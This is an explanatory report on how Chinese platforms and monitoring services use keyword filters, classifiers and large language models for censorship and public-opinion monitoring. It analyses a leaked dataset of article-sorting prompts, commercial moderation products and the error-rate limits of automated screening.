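# How large language models are used for state censorship in China

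## How online censorship works in China and where language models enter

Online censorship in China is the removal, blocking or demotion of internet material that the party-state forbids. The state does part of this itself, chiefly through the Great Firewall, a filtering system that has blocked Chinese users' access to many foreign websites since the late 1990s. The companies that run Chinese sites and apps are mainly responsible for censoring what people post on them. They use word lists, software that sorts text and images, and large staffs of human reviewers. In the past few years, they have also gained large language models (LLMs), which are programs trained on very large amounts of text that can follow written instructions, including instructions to sort or judge other text. LLMs power chatbots such as DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot, and they can also flag users' posts that touch on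 forbidden subjects.

### Platform liability

Chinese law makes websites and apps responsible for finding and removing forbidden content that their users post. This duty is known as platform liability, and Chinese regulators call it the platform's "primary responsibility". In *Platform Responsibility with Chinese Characteristics*, Wang traces it to a regulation from 2000 that required all internet information providers to watch for illegal content and stop its distribution immediately. Regulators put more emphasis on the duty from about 2014, as platforms became people's main source of news, and every relevant regulation since 2017 has included it. The big platforms (WeChat, the microblogging site Weibo, the video app Douyin) belong to private companies. Unlike a Chinese newspaper, Weibo has no official sponsor that answers for what it publishes, so the state puts pressure on the company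 through its legal duties and its licence.

American law shields platforms from liability for most of what their users post. In the European Union, a platform keeps its immunity if it takes down illegal content once it knows about it. Neither system requires companies to monitor everything, whereas Chinese rules require monitoring in real time. Some scholars therefore describe the Chinese model as "strict liability". Wang thinks the label is only partly right. A platform may be strictly liable to the regulator for hosting politically sensitive material, but if a post defames a private person, the platform owes no damages as long as it acts promptly on the complaint, much as in Europe. Platforms seem to have responded to this difference, since by Wang's account they usually pay much more attention to political content than to discrimination or obscenity.

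Before China regulated generative AI in 2023, three sets of rules defined companies' duty to censor. One of them, the Cybersecurity Law, took effect in June 2017. DigiChina's English translation, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2018), shows that its prohibitions are broad: users may not endanger "national security, national honor, and national interests", incite subversion or separatism, or spread false information that disrupts the social order. A company that discovers forbidden information must stop its transmission, delete it or otherwise deal with it, keep a record, and report the matter to the authorities.

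The second set of rules came from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the state and party body that regulates online content, and has been in force since March 2020. *Provisions on the Ecological Governance of Network Information Contents*, translated by Hao, lists eleven categories of illegal content, including "harming the honor or interests of the State", slandering heroes and martyrs, and spreading rumours. Nine further categories cover merely "adverse" material, such as gossip, exaggerated headlines and improper comments on disasters. Platforms must keep illegal content off their services, "prevent and reject" adverse content, and employ enough trained staff for their size. Much of this predates the 2020 rules. The list in the 2000 regulation, given in China Daily's *Administration of Internet Information Services Procedures*, opens in almost the same way, with opposition to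 the constitution's basic principles and then threats to state security.

The third set of rules, in force since March 2022, governs recommendation algorithms, the programs that choose what each user sees. According to DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), providers must "uphold mainstream value orientations" and spread "positive energy", an official phrase for uplifting and politically approved content. Even before chatbots became a mass product, the rules also required providers to build "feature databases" for identifying unlawful and harmful information.

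None of these rules specifies whether a particular joke about a minister may stay up, so the company has to guess. It risks a penalty if it leaves up a post that the regulator considers illegal, whereas removing a harmless post only annoys a user who, according to *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), has no formal way to appeal. Companies therefore probably delete too much on the whole, but Wang notes that WeChat and Weibo often let through, at least for a time, individual posts that challenge the official account of events.

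The fines were modest for a long time. Regulators fined Weibo 44 times between January and November 2021, for a total of 14.3 million yuan, or about 325,000 yuan (some 50,000 dollars) per fine. The 2017 law capped the fine for a single breach of the duty to delete at 500,000 yuan. The amended law of October 2025 raises the cap to 10 million yuan, about 1.5 million dollars, for breaches with exceptionally severe consequences. According to CSET's translation, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), the authorities may also fine a company at the first breach, whereas previously they had to wait until it refused to correct itself or the case was serious. Even the new maximum is small for a firm the size of Tencent, which owns WeChat. Officials can also suspend a service, close it or revoke its licence. This heavier threat helps to explain why Chinese platforms, in Wang's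 account, seldom contest a regulator's decision.

In a policy brief for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, Ryan and colleagues describe the companies as "deputy sheriffs". The party sets the limits and the companies enforce them. The China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media, reports that many firms employ thousands of people for this work at their own expense, and some employ tens of thousands. Companies therefore have a financial reason to automate the work, whether or not they support the policy, and several of the largest now sell censorship systems to others.

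### Public-opinion monitoring

Alongside deletion, an industry developed for public-opinion monitoring (*yuqing*), which tracks online discussion and warns governments and companies of sensitive topics. The China Media Project dates its rise to a scandal in June 2007. Parents searching rural Shanxi province for their missing children had exposed a complex of brick kilns where more than 400 migrant workers, including children, lived in slave-like conditions. The story spread online faster than officials could contain it, and they saw how quickly public anger could build there.

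By 2008 a service industry was forming in response. State media such as the *People's Daily* and the Xinhua news agency set up monitoring centres, as did technology firms and universities. Their analysts collected posts and articles, looked for stories that were gaining attention, and reported to clients. In 2013 the newspaper *Southern Weekly* found that local governments made up 57 percent of the clients. The online arm of the *People's Daily* was about to pass 100 million yuan (16 million dollars) in annual revenue from this work. Zhu Huaxin, who ran its monitoring centre, called the analysts "weathermen" and "forecasters".

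Monitoring produces warnings and reports, while deletion is a separate step, usually taken by someone else. Suppose a county government learns from its monitoring service that a video of a land seizure is spreading. It may publish a statement, compensate the family, flood the discussion with friendlier comments or try to have the video taken down. Under the Cybersecurity Law, the competent authorities demand the removal and the platform carries it out. Ryan and colleagues list suppression, amplification and the steering of conversations as possible responses under the official heading of "public-opinion management". Monitoring can lead to censorship, and often exists to serve it, but evidence that a system sorts articles by political sensitivity does not show that anyone deleted them.

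This industry wanted to automate its work well before LLMs. In 2016 *China Social Sciences Today*, a journal under the central government, urged it to adopt "big data" because discussion was moving faster than analysts could follow. Eefung, a company founded in Changsha in 2010, offers tools of this kind. One monitors social networks around the clock and sends early warnings. Another helps analysts draft reports, which the company claims makes drafting more than ten times as fast.

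### Three ways to find a forbidden post

Whether the aim is to delete a post or to report it, someone has to find it first. Consider an invented example. A user writes:

> The old emperor ordered every mirror out of the palace. Each one had shown him a man who should have gone home ten years ago. The ministers admired the bare walls.

The post is aimed at a living leader who, in the writer's view, has stayed in power too long. It names nobody, mentions no modern office and contains no banned word.

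The oldest method is a keyword list. People choose the forbidden terms, and a program checks each post for them. The program needs no training and very little computing power, and its behaviour is easy to predict. It misses the emperor post, though, because the post contains no listed term. The censor could add "emperor", but the program would then block history lessons, museum notices and fan pages for costume dramas. These would be false positives, permitted items flagged as forbidden.

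Filtering for combinations of words is more precise than filtering for single words. Researchers found in 2016 that WeChat did both, according to *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* by Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues. A rule that requires both "emperor" and "ten years" would catch this post and leave most museum posts alone, but it would miss a version that used "village headman" and "twelve winters" instead.

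A classifier is a program that sorts content into fixed categories, here "forbidden" and "permitted". To build one, people usually start by marking thousands of old posts with the right category, which is called data labelling. The program then adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as often as possible. It gives each new post a score from 0 to 1, and the operator chooses the score above which to block a post or send it to a reviewer.

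Such a program can pick up patterns that nobody wrote down, including sarcastic phrasing that often appeared in forbidden posts. Whether it catches the emperor post therefore depends on the labelled posts it was trained on. If they included many palace satires marked as forbidden, the post may score high, but so will some innocent stories about palaces. If they included none, the post will look like historical fiction. Fixing this requires labelling new examples and retraining the program, and by then users may have switched to a different joke.

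Lowering the cut-off catches more satire but also flags more harmless posts, which can far outnumber the satire because disguised criticism is rare. If 100 posts in a million are disguised criticism, a classifier that catches 80 of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest would flag about 10,000 harmless posts. Fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct, and someone would have to review them all or accept the false positives. The same arithmetic applies to any detection method, including LLMs.

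An LLM can sort posts using only a description of what to look for. The operator writes a prompt, an instruction given to the model along with the post, which might read: "Decide whether this post criticises a current national leader, including through satire or historical allusion. Answer yes or no and give your reason." No one has to label thousands of examples of emperor satire first. The model's training text will have contained many stories about emperors and much commentary that used them to discuss the present, so it has a fair chance of connecting the mirrors and the ten years with a ruler who will not retire. The main novelty is that when the forbidden subject changes, an employee only has to rewrite a sentence. In a remark reprinted by Global Voices, Xiao Qiang, who studies Chinese censorship at the University of California, Berkeley, says he expects models trained on prompts of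 this sort to make the state's control of information much more efficient and fine-grained than keyword filters and human reviewers could. This is a judgement about what the technique could do, and the remark includes no measured error rate.

An LLM can misjudge the same three sentences, which could be the opening of a children's story. They are criticism because of who posted them, when, and what readers had been talking about that week, and the model has none of this information unless the operator supplies it. If the operator tells it to flag every possible allusion, it will also flag ordinary tales about bad kings, but if told to flag only clear cases, it will miss the post. The wording of the instruction in effect does the same job as the classifier's cut-off. The same model may also answer differently when it gets the same post twice. Running a large model on every post costs far more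 than checking a list, which is a reason to keep the list for the easy cases.

A prompt also doesn't cover subjects that the party starts objecting to after it is written. Someone must notice that mirrors, for example, have become a sensitive subject before anyone can add them to the instructions. In a sample of about 100 Chinese job advertisements for content reviewers from 2025, Ryan and colleagues found employers still asking for "political acumen" and a feel for the news. They conclude that machines flag words and images at scale but struggle with political nuance and shifting limits. Job advertisements are indirect evidence, since they show what companies think they need and not how often their software fails. Still, companies under pressure to cut costs are unlikely to keep recruiting people for a task that they trust software to do alone.

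### Three roles for language models

An LLM can help a censor in several ways, which public discussion tends to conflate. One is sorting other people's speech. When a user writes something, the model's output helps a company or an official decide whether to delete it, note it in a monitoring report or do nothing.

Companies also censor what their own chatbots say, which doesn't require removing other users' posts. When a person asks about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, for example, the service may refuse to answer, give the official version or delete an answer that has already begun to appear. Ablove and colleagues tested five Chinese chatbot services in March 2025 and found that some of this blocking came from filters outside the model, which act on the user's question, the answer or web search results.

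Censoring a chatbot's answers and using a language model to censor people's posts are easy to confuse because the same companies do both, under the same regulator and often with related technology. Global Voices, for example, goes straight from describing how Chinese chatbots are trained to censor their own answers to discussing a leaked dataset of prompts for classifying articles, as if the dataset were an example of that training. But a model that sorts articles for a monitoring service might answer questions quite freely, and a heavily censored chatbot might never be used to check anyone's posts.

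LLMs can also write reports and propaganda for the state or its supporters. Global Voices cites a report by OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, on Chinese actors who used its products to generate comments attacking dissidents and to publish anti-American comments in Spanish for readers in Latin America. Some also used them to monitor social media for criticism of China, which is a form of sorting. Propaganda adds speech rather than removing it and requires different evidence, so this report focuses on the sorting of people's posts and the censorship of chatbots' answers.

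## What the leaked dataset contains and what it shows

In March 2025 the China Media Project and the American technology site TechCrunch reported on a large collection of Chinese articles, stored with instructions for a language model to sort them. Marc Hofer, who writes the newsletter NetAskari, had found it on an unsecured server. The evidence indicates that someone was using an LLM, or preparing to use one, to sort news and commentary by subject for a public-opinion monitoring service. Press reports often describe the collection as training data for a censorship model, which goes beyond the evidence.

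### What Hofer found

The data sat on a Baidu server in an Elasticsearch database, a common tool for storing and searching large amounts of text. Global Voices gives the size as 300 gigabytes and counts 133,000 pieces of content with prompts, but the two figures can hardly refer to the same material. That would be about 2.3 megabytes per item, whereas a Chinese article of 2,000 characters takes up about 6 kilobytes and even a long prompt adds only a few more. Most of the 300 gigabytes must therefore be something else, perhaps images, page code, duplicates or uncounted articles.

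The dataset's 133,000 items are better read as articles to sort than as articles that someone found objectionable. Global Voices describes them only as content that comes with instructions for classifying it, and the categories in those instructions include sport and culture. *Advanced Chinese AI Censorship System Exposed by Dataset Leaked Online* (Apostol, 2025) instead calls them "flagged examples", which implies that a model had already picked them out as sensitive.

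The China Media Project, which examined a small portion of the data, dates the articles to roughly February to December 2024. ForkLog's *Data Leak Reveals Extent of Censorship in China* (2025), a summary of the TechCrunch report, also dates the latest entries to December 2024. Apostol infers from the recent dates that the system was in active use, but a prototype would contain recent articles too. The 133,000 articles average about 400 a day over eleven months, which is far too few to be everything posted on a platform like Weibo. That volume would fit a news feed collected for clients or a sample for testing, although the count may leave out much of what was on the server.

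The articles range from official announcements in state media to sensationalist opinion pieces from "self-media" accounts (*zimeiti*), which individuals and small outfits run on the big platforms. ForkLog mentions complaints about rural poverty, a news report about bribery involving a party member, and an account of corrupt police persecuting entrepreneurs.

### From article to label

Each article comes with the same instruction. In the China Media Project's translation, it describes the model as a "meticulous and serious data annotator for public sentiment management", who must analyse the article fully and decide which category it belongs to. The stated goal is to "filter the information for use in public opinion monitoring services". The model chooses from 38 categories, each with a description.

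Three of the 38 categories are marked "highest priority": social developments, current affairs developments, and information related to the military. Under current affairs, the instruction includes "Taiwan's political situation", which the project says is the only explicit example for any category.

One of the articles that the project describes offers advice to families whose relatives the Shanghai police have detained without charge. To sort it, a program would send the model the instruction and the article as a single text. The model would compare the article with the 38 descriptions. The description of social developments includes "social problems, livelihood contradictions, emergencies", and the project treats the article as an example of that category. The model then replies in JSON, a format that lays out text so that other programs can read it. With an invented field name, the reply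 might be:

> {"category": "social developments"}

Once the article has a label, another program can file it with others on the same subject, put it in a report or pass it to an analyst. The label doesn't record whether the article criticises the police, gives sound advice or should be taken down. A statement by the Shanghai police defending the same detentions could well get the same label.

The project also gave the prompt and a news article to Baidu's Ernie Bot, which returned one of the listed categories in code format. This shows that a public chatbot can do the job without special training. We can learn little about accuracy from the trial, because the project doesn't report an error rate or compare Ernie Bot's answers with a human annotator's. We also can't use the trial to identify the operator's model, which ForkLog calls "unnamed", because most capable LLMs could follow an instruction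 this simple.

Some articles fitted more than one category. The project found reports of officials sentenced for corruption under both social developments and current affairs. A corrupt mayor's trial is both a political event and a social problem, so similar reports could easily be labelled differently. This would matter to a client who had asked for only one of the categories, but it makes little difference to a service that wants to see the most sensitive subjects first, because both categories have the highest priority. The project does not explain whether it found these labels in the data or produced them in its own trials.

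### Sorting by subject or flagging dissent

Most press reports describe a system for finding dissent. ForkLog reports that the model was meant to immediately flag sensitive material about politics, social life and the military. The subjects included pollution and food-safety scandals, financial fraud, labour disputes that could lead to protests, troop movements, military exercises and weapons. Xiao Qiang, the Berkeley researcher, examined the dataset and interpreted it as evidence that the authorities want to use LLMs to strengthen repression.

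ForkLog reports that the model is supposed to immediately flag satire that uses a historical analogy to comment on "current political figures". This rule would catch the post about the emperor and his mirrors, if the model detected the analogy. The rule is hard to explain if the system only sorts articles by subject. A model can recognise an article about the army from its vocabulary, but recognising satire requires working out what the writer means. An operator who only wanted to organise an archive would have little reason to ask for that.

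The China Media Project's analysis doesn't mention satire, but both accounts could be accurate. The server may have held several versions of the prompt, or satire may appear in a category's description, which the project would not have counted as an example. ForkLog is also retelling another outlet's report, so some of the wording may have changed. The project read the instruction itself but looked at only a small part of the data. Until someone publishes the full set of prompts, this second-hand report of a satire clause remains the best evidence that the system looked for criticism.

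Other details in the press reports are weaker evidence. ForkLog reports that the Chinese word for Taiwan occurs more than 15,000 times. If all 133,000 items carried a prompt containing that word, the prompts alone would account for at least 133,000 occurrences, so probably either the count covers only the articles or the prompt that mentions Taiwan accompanied only some of them. A long article about Taiwan may use the name thirty times, so 15,000 mentions is not obviously a lot for a year's worth of Chinese news and commentary. ForkLog also cites an anecdote about the transience of power, a sensitive theme under one-party rule. Its presence shows that someone collected the text, but not that a model flagged it.

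The articles that the China Media Project read are much more consistent with sorting by subject than with flagging content for deletion. A censor who deleted everything the model labeled would remove the state's own good news, such as a bulletin about goodwill between Indian and Chinese soldiers on their Himalayan border in October 2024, which was part of a state media campaign to improve relations. Another article argued that the United States was reconsidering its use of Taiwan as a "tool" against China, a view close to Beijing's own. The crime stories include one about a doctor imprisoned for fraudulent diagnoses and another about a headhunter who illegally obtained the personal information of at least 12,000 people. The project found that the model seemed to sort articles only by subject, regardless of their accuracy or reliability.

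A dissent detector would explain the order of priority. Someone building a neutral archive would have no particular reason to rank social unrest and the military above business or sport. Each of the top three categories covers matters that, according to the project, have led to what the authorities regard as instability online. The brick-kiln scandal that gave rise to the monitoring industry, for example, would have come under social developments.

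The two readings are compatible if the labels were a first step. A monitoring service might use an LLM to select all the day's news about the army, Taiwan and social conflict, then use a human reviewer or a second prompt to identify the hostile articles. Friendly articles would pass the first step because it selected only by topic. This seems the most likely explanation of what the project found, though neither the project nor ForkLog describes a second step. A prompt asking for an article's attitude to the government, or a JSON field for recording it, would be good evidence of one.

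### Labels, training and deletion

The collection is training data if its owner used the LLM's answers to train a model. A company could have an LLM label thousands of articles cheaply, then train a small classifier on the labeled articles to sort many more at lower cost. The prompt's phrase "data annotator" is consistent with this use.

The China Media Project connects the dataset with a wider push to automate data labelling. The National Development and Reform Commission, the government's main economic planning body, issued guidelines for the labelling industry in late 2024. The state broadcaster CCTV reported in early 2025 that machines did about 60 percent of data labelling. The project also points to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built partly by prompting an earlier model and collecting its responses. This makes it quite plausible that a Chinese company would use an LLM to produce training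 data, but it doesn't establish that this company did.

The project goes further and says the data "strongly suggests" that AI is automating work once done by tens of thousands of human content reviewers. This conflates annotators, who only label material, with content reviewers, who decide whether a post stays up. The CCTV figure covers annotation across the whole AI industry, so it can't show how many reviewers a censorship system has replaced.

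The owner could also have used the labels directly, without training a model on them. The model would categorize each incoming article, and a program would file it for a client. This is the simpler reading of the instruction, which says its purpose is to filter information for monitoring services. Evidence of training would include records of a training run, a set of labelled articles held back for testing, or the resulting model. Neither the China Media Project nor ForkLog reports finding any of these.

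Some of the confusion may come from Xiao's much-quoted remark about an LLM "trained on such instructions". His point about efficiency doesn't depend on the word "trained", since a model can follow an instruction given when it is used, as Ernie Bot did. Global Voices' link to chatbots' own answers has even less support. According to ForkLog, TechCrunch thought the system was mainly for filtering information among Chinese internet users and mentioned strengthening the censorship of domestic AI models only as another possible use. A developer could, for instance, use the labels to remove sensitive articles from a chatbot's training data, but the quoted prompt doesn't mention such a plan.

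Another link to deletion looks stronger. Two of the articles the project describes had disappeared from the internet by the time it wrote about them. One was the piece on the United States and Taiwan, and the other argued that an increasingly militaristic North Korea, backed by Russia, had made the region a "powder keg". Both dealt with priority subjects, and the project reports that Chinese military journalists have long complained of "false and negative information" from self-media accounts. A platform may well have removed the two articles.

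But writers also delete their own articles, accounts close, and platforms remove material for copyright or spam. The project doesn't say who took the two articles down or why. Even if a platform removed them for political reasons, it may have acted on a keyword or a complaint without seeing the labels. A useful test would compare the share of articles in the priority categories that had vanished with the share for sport or culture articles of the same age. A large gap would show that the categories correlate with deletion, but showing that the labels caused the deletions would still require a record of the labels reaching the people or programs that removed the articles.

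### Who made it

The server belonged to Baidu, but Baidu may not have created the data. Baidu rents servers to other businesses, and a customer's unsecured database would also be exposed at a Baidu address. ForkLog reports that the dataset contains no information about its creator, and Apostol calls Baidu's involvement unclear.

The China Media Project's article is inconsistent about whether the dataset came from Baidu. It says it could not confirm Baidu as the source, but later refers to "Baidu's dataset" and says the data "strongly suggests that Baidu is using AI" to replace manual work. Near the end, it raises the question of whether Baidu developed the categories or regulators imposed them, but omits the possibility that neither did. The only evidence it gives for Baidu's authorship is the location of the server. The successful trial on Ernie Bot doesn't support Baidu's authorship, for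 the same reason that it can't identify the model.

Many other companies could be behind the dataset. Ryan and colleagues name Baidu, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of Douyin, as leading sellers of tools for content moderation and public-opinion management. They also count thousands of small and medium-sized companies that work in censorship as subcontractors, AI developers and suppliers of human reviewers. Any of these companies might want a system that sorts articles into 38 categories. A small contractor is perhaps more likely than a technology giant to leave a database open, though this is only a guess.

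The government's part is just as uncertain. Michael Caster, head of the Asia programme at the human rights organisation Article 19, thinks the prompt's wording strongly suggests an official purpose. ForkLog paraphrases him as saying that the CAC controls "public opinion management" and that the term usually refers to censorship and propaganda. The China Media Project translates the stated purpose as "public opinion monitoring services", which is also the name of a commercial industry. Its main clients have been local governments, but companies also buy the service to protect their brands. The project searched for published CAC regulations that used the three priority categories and found none, though an unpublished order remains possible.

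The choice of priorities narrows the field of likely users. A consumer brand would have little need to make the army and Taiwan top priorities. A local government, a state media monitoring centre or a propaganda office would have an obvious use for such a list. So would a platform that wanted to know which articles it carried were most likely to get it into trouble with the regulator, and it could have drawn up the list without any official telling it to.

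## How platforms screen posts with AI and how well it works

A commercial screening system gives each post a score, then blocks it, shows it to fewer people, lets it through or sends it to a human reviewer. Ryan and colleagues describe several such systems in their policy brief, covering Baidu's in the most detail. In Baidu's system, the Content Censoring Platform screens posts automatically, and the Human–Machine Review Platform organises the work of the people who check the results. Both products reportedly run on Baidu's Ernie models.

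### From a post to a decision

Suppose a small discussion forum has bought both products, and a user posts the story of the emperor who ordered the mirrors out of his palace. The forum's software sends the text to the Content Censoring Platform, which also handles images, audio, video and live streams. The platform checks for pornography, abusive advertising, material that causes "nausea/discomfort", and prohibited content, which presumably includes political satire. A model estimates the probability that the post breaks a rule, and the system compares that probability with the forum's cut-offs.

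As a made-up example, a platform might immediately block posts that score above 0.9 and let through those that score below 0.4. The emperor post scores 0.6, which falls between the two cut-offs, so the system can limit how many people see it or queue it for a reviewer. Reduced reach is harder to notice than deletion because the author may still see the post in its usual place.

The Human–Machine Review Platform sorts posts into a high-risk queue and a standard one. A reviewer who has followed the week's gossip about the leadership recognises the allusion in the palace satire and deletes the story. The platform logs the decision with a tag for the relevant rule, and the company rechecks a sample of decisions for quality. Baidu says it then uses the reviewers' decisions to further train its models. Similar satires will probably get higher risk scores as a result, as will some harmless stories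 about palaces. The user's account also receives risk points, and repeated violations bring heavier penalties.

Tencent's equivalent is the Tianyu Intelligent Content Risk Control Platform, which analyses text, images, audio and video. Tencent uses it on WeChat and its older messaging service QQ, and sells it to smaller internet and media companies. Another Tencent system scores users' behaviour as well as their posts. Its workplace version can check nicknames, group chats and internal announcements.

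### A market for compliance

Companies buy these products because platforms are liable for what their users post. Any Chinese company that lets people post has to look for forbidden content, even if its main business is games or shopping. Few small firms can afford to build the software, but Baidu and Tencent had to build it for their own services and can sell it to others at little extra cost. The customer gets a working filter without having to label thousands of posts, plus a log of decisions to show the regulator if the filter misses something.

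Baidu also offers a version that runs on the client's own servers, which suits government bodies and state-linked firms that must keep their data in China. The company reports that it has worked with the police on more than 100 fraud and cybercrime cases. A political case could follow the same route from a flagged post to the police.

It is less clear how much of the screening LLMs do. Ryan and colleagues conclude that AI "now performs much of the work of online censorship", but their account also covers keyword lists, ranking algorithms and automated moderation in general, much of which is older than chatbots. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) describes deep learning, the training of large neural networks, as already helping human censors and sometimes replacing them.

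Baidu provides the clearest evidence of LLM use because it emphasizes that an LLM reviews borderline images. However, the company has used the name Ernie since 2019, when it referred to much smaller models that engineers had to train separately for each task, so the name alone does not show that a system uses an LLM. The brief attributes Tianyu to Tencent's AI research but does not link it to an LLM.

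It is hard to tell from outside which method a platform used to censor a message, as an incident from September 2025 shows. Microphones at a military parade in Beijing had picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. Law (2026) recounts in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* that a WeChat user then sent a colleague a joke about Xi and "immortality". The message appeared in the desktop app but vanished from the sender's phone, and the colleague never received it. Another user tried the same phrase with the same result. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, presents this as an example of censorship that powerful AI systems now make possible, but a simple list of banned phrases would have had the same effect.

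Most of what outsiders know about the Baidu and Tencent products comes from the companies' own marketing. This marketing is good evidence of what they sell and how they want customers to use it, but much weaker evidence of how accurate the products are. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) warn in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that vendors of surveillance technology may overstate its reliability to the governments that buy it. Baidu and Tencent have the same incentive when they sell to other companies.

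### What language models add

Xiao Qiang expects LLMs to make censorship more efficient and fine-grained. This is plausible because a written instruction can specify distinctions that a word list can't. For example, an operator could tell a model to allow complaints about a local hospital but flag those that blame the central government.

The saving may matter most to small firms. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) predicted that language models would allow accurate text classifiers to be built from only a few examples, which could reduce the cost of identifying dissent. Ryan and colleagues report that since 2023 even minor platforms have adopted AI compliance tools that only the technology giants used to have. Some can now buy in a few days a system that once took a team of engineers and labellers to build, although their brief doesn't separate the effect of LLMs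 from that of cheaper AI in general.

Claims about speed are less informative. In its summary of an event at which Xiao spoke, the National Endowment for Democracy, a foundation that the US Congress funds, says Chinese AI can screen a million posts in less than a second. At 50 characters a post, that would be more than 50 million characters a second. A word list or a small classifier could do this on ordinary servers, but an LLM would need enormous computing power. The figure also doesn't show how many posts would be classified correctly.

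Companies still hire people to review content. The 2025 job advertisements that Ryan and colleagues collected are mostly for entry-level jobs paying 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month (420 to 840 dollars), which is below the average salary in major cities. Applicants usually need a bachelor's degree, basic computer skills, political judgement and the ability to follow detailed guidelines. A few advertisements ask for knowledge of anime, games or online novels, because reviewers of that material have to understand the in-jokes.

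According to the advertisements, reviewers also help "optimise" the software. They report harmless posts that it flagged and forbidden ones that it missed, and point out new slang and coded references. This helps automate the easier part of their own job. Review managers, who typically earn 10,000 to 20,000 yuan, organise how these reports reach the engineers.

Ryan and colleagues expect better AI to reduce the need for reviewers. A sample from a single year can't show whether that has begun. They cite research by the Open Technology Fund, an American organisation that supports internet freedom, which counted more than 3,000 human resources firms recruiting or supplying censorship staff in 2025. At the wages these staff earn, a company may find it cheaper to keep people for the hard cases than to pay for software that could handle them.

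### Errors at scale

The number of reviewers a platform needs depends heavily on how often its software flags harmless posts. A hypothetical platform might receive 10 million posts a day, of which 0.1 percent, or 10,000, are forbidden. If its software catches 95 percent of the forbidden posts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others, it produces 9,500 correct flags and 99,900 wrong ones, so fewer than one flag in eleven is correct. If the software wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of harmless posts, the wrong flags fall to 9,990 and nearly half of all flags are correct. In both cases the software misses 500 forbidden posts.

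Anastasopoulos and Lian build a general argument on this kind of arithmetic. Any cut-off that catches more opponents also punishes more innocent people. They call this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma" and argue that better AI can't remove it, because real threats will always be rare. Some errors will remain at any cut-off, but their claim that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events goes too far. In the example above, reducing the false-positive rate to a tenth of its original level raised the share of flags that were correct from 9 percent to 49 percent without letting through any more forbidden posts.

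Even the version with the higher false-positive rate, which is wrong about most of the posts it flags, would cut the platform's reviewing work by almost 99 percent. If a reviewer can check 1,000 posts a day, checking every post by hand would take 10,000 people. Checking only the flagged posts would take about 110 people at the higher false-positive rate and about 20 at the lower one. At 4,500 yuan a month each, the middle of the most common pay range, the monthly wage bill would fall from 45 million yuan to 495,000 or 90,000.

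An LLM could reduce the wrong flags further without processing all 10 million posts. Suppose a classifier that takes little compute and has the 1 percent error rate screens every post first, and an LLM checks only the 109,400 posts it flags. If the LLM confirms 95 percent of the forbidden posts among them and 10 percent of the harmless ones, reviewers receive 9,025 correct flags and 9,990 wrong ones. But the platform now misses 975 forbidden posts instead of 500. Baidu's use of LLMs for borderline images suggests that it divides the work in a similar way.

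A company could also skip the reviewers and delete everything the software flags. At a 1 percent false-positive rate, it would delete one harmless post in a hundred. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect such errors to build up public anger, and their main example is the health code that China used during the pandemic. A red code could confine people to their homes, and in 2022 local officials in Henan reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest. Having a harmless post deleted is a much smaller grievance than being confined to one's home. Given the penalties for leaving forbidden posts up, many companies will probably accept a high rate of false positives.

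### The authoritarian data problem

Censorship software may also get worse at finding forbidden posts when the censor needs it most. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the political scientist Eddie Yang attributes this to an "authoritarian data problem". A classifier learns to recognise dissent from examples, but people who fear punishment don't write them. The more repression there is, the less information the training data contains about what people would otherwise say.

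Self-censorship can contribute to this shortage of training data because it keeps people from writing posts that a platform could learn from. A platform can still train on posts it deletes if it keeps copies. Self-censorship seems to be common. *How We Express Ourselves Freely* (2022) reports that 90.4 percent of 523 Chinese social media users surveyed admitted to at least some self-censorship, and that they censored themselves more on politically sensitive topics.

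To test the idea, Yang used 10 million Weibo posts and a political sensitivity model from a Chinese social media company he does not name. The model scored how sensitive each post was, which let Yang approximate the methods real censors use (Farrell, 2023, *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*). He then compared how well AI identified content for censorship under different levels of repression and with different training data.

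The classifier's accuracy fell as repression increased, and it fell further during crises. According to the abstract of Yang's paper, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), the larger drop occurs because people reveal their true preferences in a crisis. This explanation can work even if crisis speech is not always sincere, as long as people start writing things they had not written before and the classifier therefore has no similar examples.

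Adding more Chinese posts barely helped, because the people writing them censored themselves in the same way. Adding posts by Chinese-language users of Twitter, now X, helped considerably, because these users discussed similar subjects without the same restrictions and their posts supplied the missing examples of dissent. Farrell describes the gain as significant but gives no accuracy figures, so it is hard to judge how much a real platform would benefit. Law is more sceptical about foreign data. He points out that people on Weibo use coded language that may not appear on X, and cites simulations in which foreign data did not make up for the bias in domestic data.

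The protests against China's pandemic controls in November 2022 fit Yang's account of crises. Demonstrators held up blank sheets of paper, which had no text for a classifier to analyze. *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, a commentary from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), notes that the movement grew despite extensive online censorship. But the protests took place before Chinese companies had chatbots of the current kind, and a protest can spread by word of mouth even if censors delete posts about it efficiently.

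Yang's experiment concerns a model that learned from examples, and the result probably applies less strongly to an LLM that follows written instructions. The operator of such an LLM doesn't need a collection of forbidden posts, and the model's training text may already include data from countries without such censorship, which is the kind of data that improved Yang's results.

Censored training data may still limit how well a model screens posts. *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (Yang, 2024) points out that more than nine in ten Chinese speakers live in mainland China, so most Chinese text comes from a censored internet. Baidu's online encyclopedia has over 27 million entries, compared with 1.3 million in the Chinese Wikipedia, which China blocks. A model trained mainly on such text may recognise open criticism but miss the jokes that people use in private. If its developer also removed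 sensitive material from the training data, the model may have too little information about a forbidden event to detect an allusion to it.

Yang's dissertation, *Automating Autocracy*, includes experiments on open-source LLMs and concludes that authoritarian politics both increase and limit the usefulness of AI for repression. The most relevant test would give a current LLM a written instruction and compare its error rates on posts from before and during a crisis. Until someone publishes such a test, Yang's result is good evidence about trained classifiers but only a reason for caution about LLMs.

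### Monitoring tools in OpenAI's reports

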